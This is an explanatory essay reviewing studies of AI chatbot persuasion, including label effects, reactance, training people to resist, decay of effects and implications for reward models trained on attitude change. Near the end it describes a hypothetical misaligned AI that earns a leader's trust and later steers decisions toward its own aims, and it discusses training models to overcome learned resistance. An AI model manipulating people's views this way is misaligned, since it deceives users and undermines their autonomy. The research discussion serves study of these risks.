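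Chatbots have shifted views on policies more than views on candidates, which fits the idea that people resist persuasion more when they are committed to an opinion. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* tested short conversations with chatbots during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. In the 2025 British study, the average conversation moved people who initially disagreed with a policy position by 15.2 points. The studies differ in country, length and design, so we can't attribute the whole gap to commitment. But Americans' views of Donald Trump are much more settled than British people's views of some of the 707 issues in that study.

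Research on campaigns before chatbots found even smaller effects. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on American campaigns that randomly assigned who got a visit, call, letter or ad. Their best estimate of the average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. They found exceptions when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had worked hard to find persuadable voters. Early contact also had effects when measured immediately, but those had faded by election day.

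This finding applies to choices between two parties, not to persuasion in general. Broockman and Kalla had also shown that a ten-minute doorstep conversation could reduce prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. In an election, most voters have a party label to go by, which outweighs anything a stranger tells them, but a question about pensions comes with no such label.

The choice of topic therefore matters a good deal for training. A reward model trained on policy conversations will learn what moves people with loosely held views, and may badly overestimate how much the same messages would move a committed voter. Collecting scores from conversations about candidates would fix that, but the effects are smaller, so each score would be less informative. Measuring an effect of 3.9 points with the same relative precision as one of 15.2 points takes about 15 times as many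 conversations.

### Does it matter that an AI wrote it?

People might also discount a message because of its source. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave each of 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They randomly told readers that an expert AI model had written it, that a human policy expert had, or nothing about its author. Everyone assigned the same policy read the same text, and about nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it.

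Support rose by 9.7 points on average. It rose 0.1 points more among readers who saw the AI label than among those who saw no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), and 1.0 points less than among those who saw the human label (−2.9 to 0.8). Compared with no label, the AI label could have reduced the message's effect by up to about 1.7 points, but a large reduction is very unlikely. Older readers were an exception, as their support rose about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human one.

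Two features of the experiment probably favoured a null result. The label described the AI as an expert, which few real disclosures would do. GPT-4o also argued from evidence and expert endorsement, which Gallegos and colleagues think may persuade people regardless of who wrote the message. They expect an AI label to reduce persuasion more when the appeal is personal and human-sounding. They also chose issues on which few people have firm views, to maximise the chance of detecting persuasion. People with firm views may look harder for a reason to dismiss a message, and the label would give them one.

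Other results on labels are mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which readers judged arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human-written. In another, people were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they didn't know the source. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports research by American political consultants in which a disclaimer made voters significantly more distrustful of a campaign video. The results probably differ largely because researchers measured different things. A reader can think less of a message because a machine wrote it and still move closer to its conclusion, as the earlier evidence on rated persuasiveness suggests.

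A label that names the author also omits the more useful fact that the author wants to persuade. In the 1,500-person disclosure experiment, people who were told about a chatbot's persuasive intent moved less, although "Sponsored" labels made no significant difference when people chose books. North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell people in the first text that they are talking to a virtual assistant. The evidence so far suggests that this rule will do more to make campaigns honest than to help people resist persuasion.

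### Pushing back under pressure

People who feel pushed sometimes resist harder, or move the other way, to protect their freedom to decide. Psychologists call this reactance, and a persuader that pressed too hard could set it off. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 management consultants who tried to check GPT-4's answers to a business problem. The harder they pushed back, the more intensely GPT-4 defended its answers.

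In the 2026 contest, there is little sign that AI put people off. Where dropout differed between groups, fewer people quit conversations with AI than with human persuaders. People who talked to Claude about donating also found it more empathetic and more enjoyable than the professional canvassers. Few of them felt any pressure, perhaps because they had agreed to the conversation, unlike voters who get unexpected political texts.

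Attitude ratings automatically reflect this kind of resistance. If a tactic irritates people, their ratings rise less or fall, and training makes the tactic rarer. This leaves out people irritated enough to quit before the second rating, but a developer can account for them by giving everyone who quits a zero or negative score.

### Are people less gullible than they seem?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than is commonly thought. In his account, we evolved to check what others tell us. We compare a claim with what we already believe, ask whether the speaker is competent and means well, weigh the reasons offered, and lean towards rejecting the claim if we find no good reason to accept it. Mercier uses this to explain why propaganda, advertising and campaigning so often fail, and why they work best when they agree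 with what people already think.

The experiments support a good part of Mercier's account. AI persuades with reasons and evidence, and knowing a single fact about a person, such as their age or party, doesn't make it more persuasive. Mercier's account also predicts that a conversation should work better than a poster, because the persuader can answer objections.

But people can check a claim against what they know only if they know something about the subject, and people in the 2026 contest mostly couldn't tell false claims from accurate ones. The vigilance Mercier describes protects people against claims that conflict with their beliefs. It seems to protect them much less against an unfamiliar statistic that fits those beliefs, especially if AI's long, fast messages leave them fewer chances to argue back, as Hackenburg and colleagues suggest.

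#### Training people to notice

Training might help people spot AI persuasion if they can't do so unaided. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a tutorial in which participants act as a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers, then choose between two replies the way a reward model would. The tutorial also shows how models come to flatter, stereotype and persuade.

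The researchers randomly assigned 274 Americans to the tutorial or to a video on the history of AI. Each person then met one of three AI agents. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money by any means, and the third recommended hotels while favouring a particular one. The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of untrained people gave in, about 37% of trained people would.

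That would be a large effect, but the confidence interval runs from a 4% to a 65% reduction, and the researchers tested people minutes after the tutorial. The success rate fell in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal, so part of the effect may be general wariness. Among people who paid, trained people gave more to the charity and less to the swindler than untrained people, which hints at better judgement, but these groups were very small.

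Measured attitude change would reflect the resistance people learn as well as the resistance they already have. A model trained on people who had taken the tutorial would be rewarded only for persuasion that still worked on them. So public education could reduce the effect of an existing persuader, but a company that kept training its model could adapt it to the resistance people had learned.

### How fast the effects fade

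Three sets of follow-up surveys measured how much of AI's effect survived in political conversations.

| Conversations | Time until follow-up | Effect straight after (points) | Effect at follow-up (points) | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British policy issues, GPT-4o (2025 study) | 1 month | – | – | 36% to 42% |
| Elections in three countries | More than a month | – | – | About a third |
| British policy issues, several AI models (2026 contest) | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
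| The same, human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |

Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone from the 2026 contest back in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the three attitude experiments responded. AI's remaining effect was 1.9 points (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' remaining effect was 0.4 points and could be zero. AI's lead in the same conversations had shrunk from 5.6 points initially to 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4).

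Persuasive effects seem to lose more than half their size within weeks and then fade slowly. If an effect shrank by the same proportion each month and 14% of it remained after ten months, 82% would remain after one month. The 2025 study found about 40%. The comparison is rough because the 14% and 40% figures come from studies that used different models and issues.

Psychologists have found that attitude change fades faster when people have not thought an argument through. AI's pace left people less time to think than the debaters' did, yet its effect did not fade faster. However, the estimate of the debaters' effect at follow-up is too imprecise to show that AI's lasts longer.

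Talking to either Claude or a canvasser about Save the Children also had no detectable effect on how much people gave when they got another £1 about four and a half months later.

The exception is the 2024 experiment on conspiracy theories, where the fall in belief lasted for two months. One possible reason is that people remember a specific rebuttal. Someone who has learned why jet fuel can weaken steel doesn't need to be told again. An opinion about the monarchy depends on many things, and friends, news and habit keep pulling it back.

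#### What fading does to a training score

If every tactic lost the same share of its effect over time, fading would not harm training, because the persuader with the largest immediate effect would also have the largest lasting one. The 2026 contest fits this, since AI led both immediately and at the later measurement, but it compared only two kinds of persuader. If some tactics produce a large change that soon fades and others a smaller change that lasts, training on immediate ratings would favour the tactics whose effects fade.

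Training on delayed ratings would avoid that but be much harder. Detecting a lead of 1.5 points takes about 14 times as many people as detecting a lead of 5.6, some participants never return, and the reward arrives late. A month's delay is tolerable for building a reward model, because researchers collect the data only once. But if a model learned from live people over a thousand updates, waiting a month for each would take more than 80 years, unless the developer ran many updates at the same time using out-of-date feedback.

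### Why some people expect influence anyway

One reply concerns price. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is real but small given that generating text costs almost nothing, presumably because most of the money is spent on reaching people.

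A better persuader would still lower the cost per voter, because it would convert more of the people it reached. If nearly all of the cost comes from reaching people, the 0.8 points that the reward model added to an effect of about 10 points would cut the cost from $60 per voter to about $56. A campaign could save as much by raising its reply rate from 1.7% to 1.84%.

Another reply is that a persuader can come back. Suppose each conversation adds E points and a share r of any change survives until the next one. Just after the latest of many conversations, the total is

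E + rE + r²E + … = E / (1 − r).

If each monthly conversation adds 10 points (E = 10) and 40% of the effect remains a month later, the total settles at about 16.7 points after each conversation and 6.7 just before the next. A single conversation would leave only about 1.4 points after ten months. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful, since Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank within a single ten-question quiz. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the questions for future work.

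#### Assistants that people already consult

The strongest reply is that some AI doesn't have to win people's attention, because they come to it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt from advancing in a mayoral primary and asked Claude how to vote. Claude linked to voter guides, described the races and advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) reports polling in which 15% of voters planned to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, roughly nine times the share who answered the campaign's texts in Tadepalli's example.

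People also trust AI assistants more than an unknown phone number, but that trust has limits. In the same polling, about a third of voters trusted candidates' own information more than AI's, and another third trusted neither. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* raises the possibility that frequent use will lead people to defer to their assistants, and that companies could then sell influence over the answers, much as search engines sell advertising.

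*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* takes the idea furthest, with a story about an elected state leader who ignores an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill. The state ends up spending $40 million on emergency repairs, and the AI spends hours helping to repair the damage. After enough episodes like this, the leader listens when the AI pushes back, and is inclined to believe it on a later decision where the AI has its own aims.

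This example is invented, but it illustrates a weak point in Mercier's account. If people judge a speaker by competence and goodwill, an adviser that has been right for a year will pass every check. Vigilance would then help the persuader, and neither a label nor a tutorial on how models work would give the leader a reason to doubt it.

There is little evidence yet that ordinary use of assistants changes votes. Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a chatbot designed to inform voters and found no clear effect on whether people reported voting or how they voted. This is reassuring about neutral assistants, but it doesn't show what a company could do with a biased one.

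Training on attitude ratings could make an assistant worse at this slower kind of influence. An assistant that argued for its own side whenever politics came up would shift attitudes by a few points each time, but its users might conclude that it was no longer on their side. The leader in the story trusted the AI because it had been useful on matters where it wasn't trying to win an argument, and a rating taken at the end of those conversations would have shown no attitude change.
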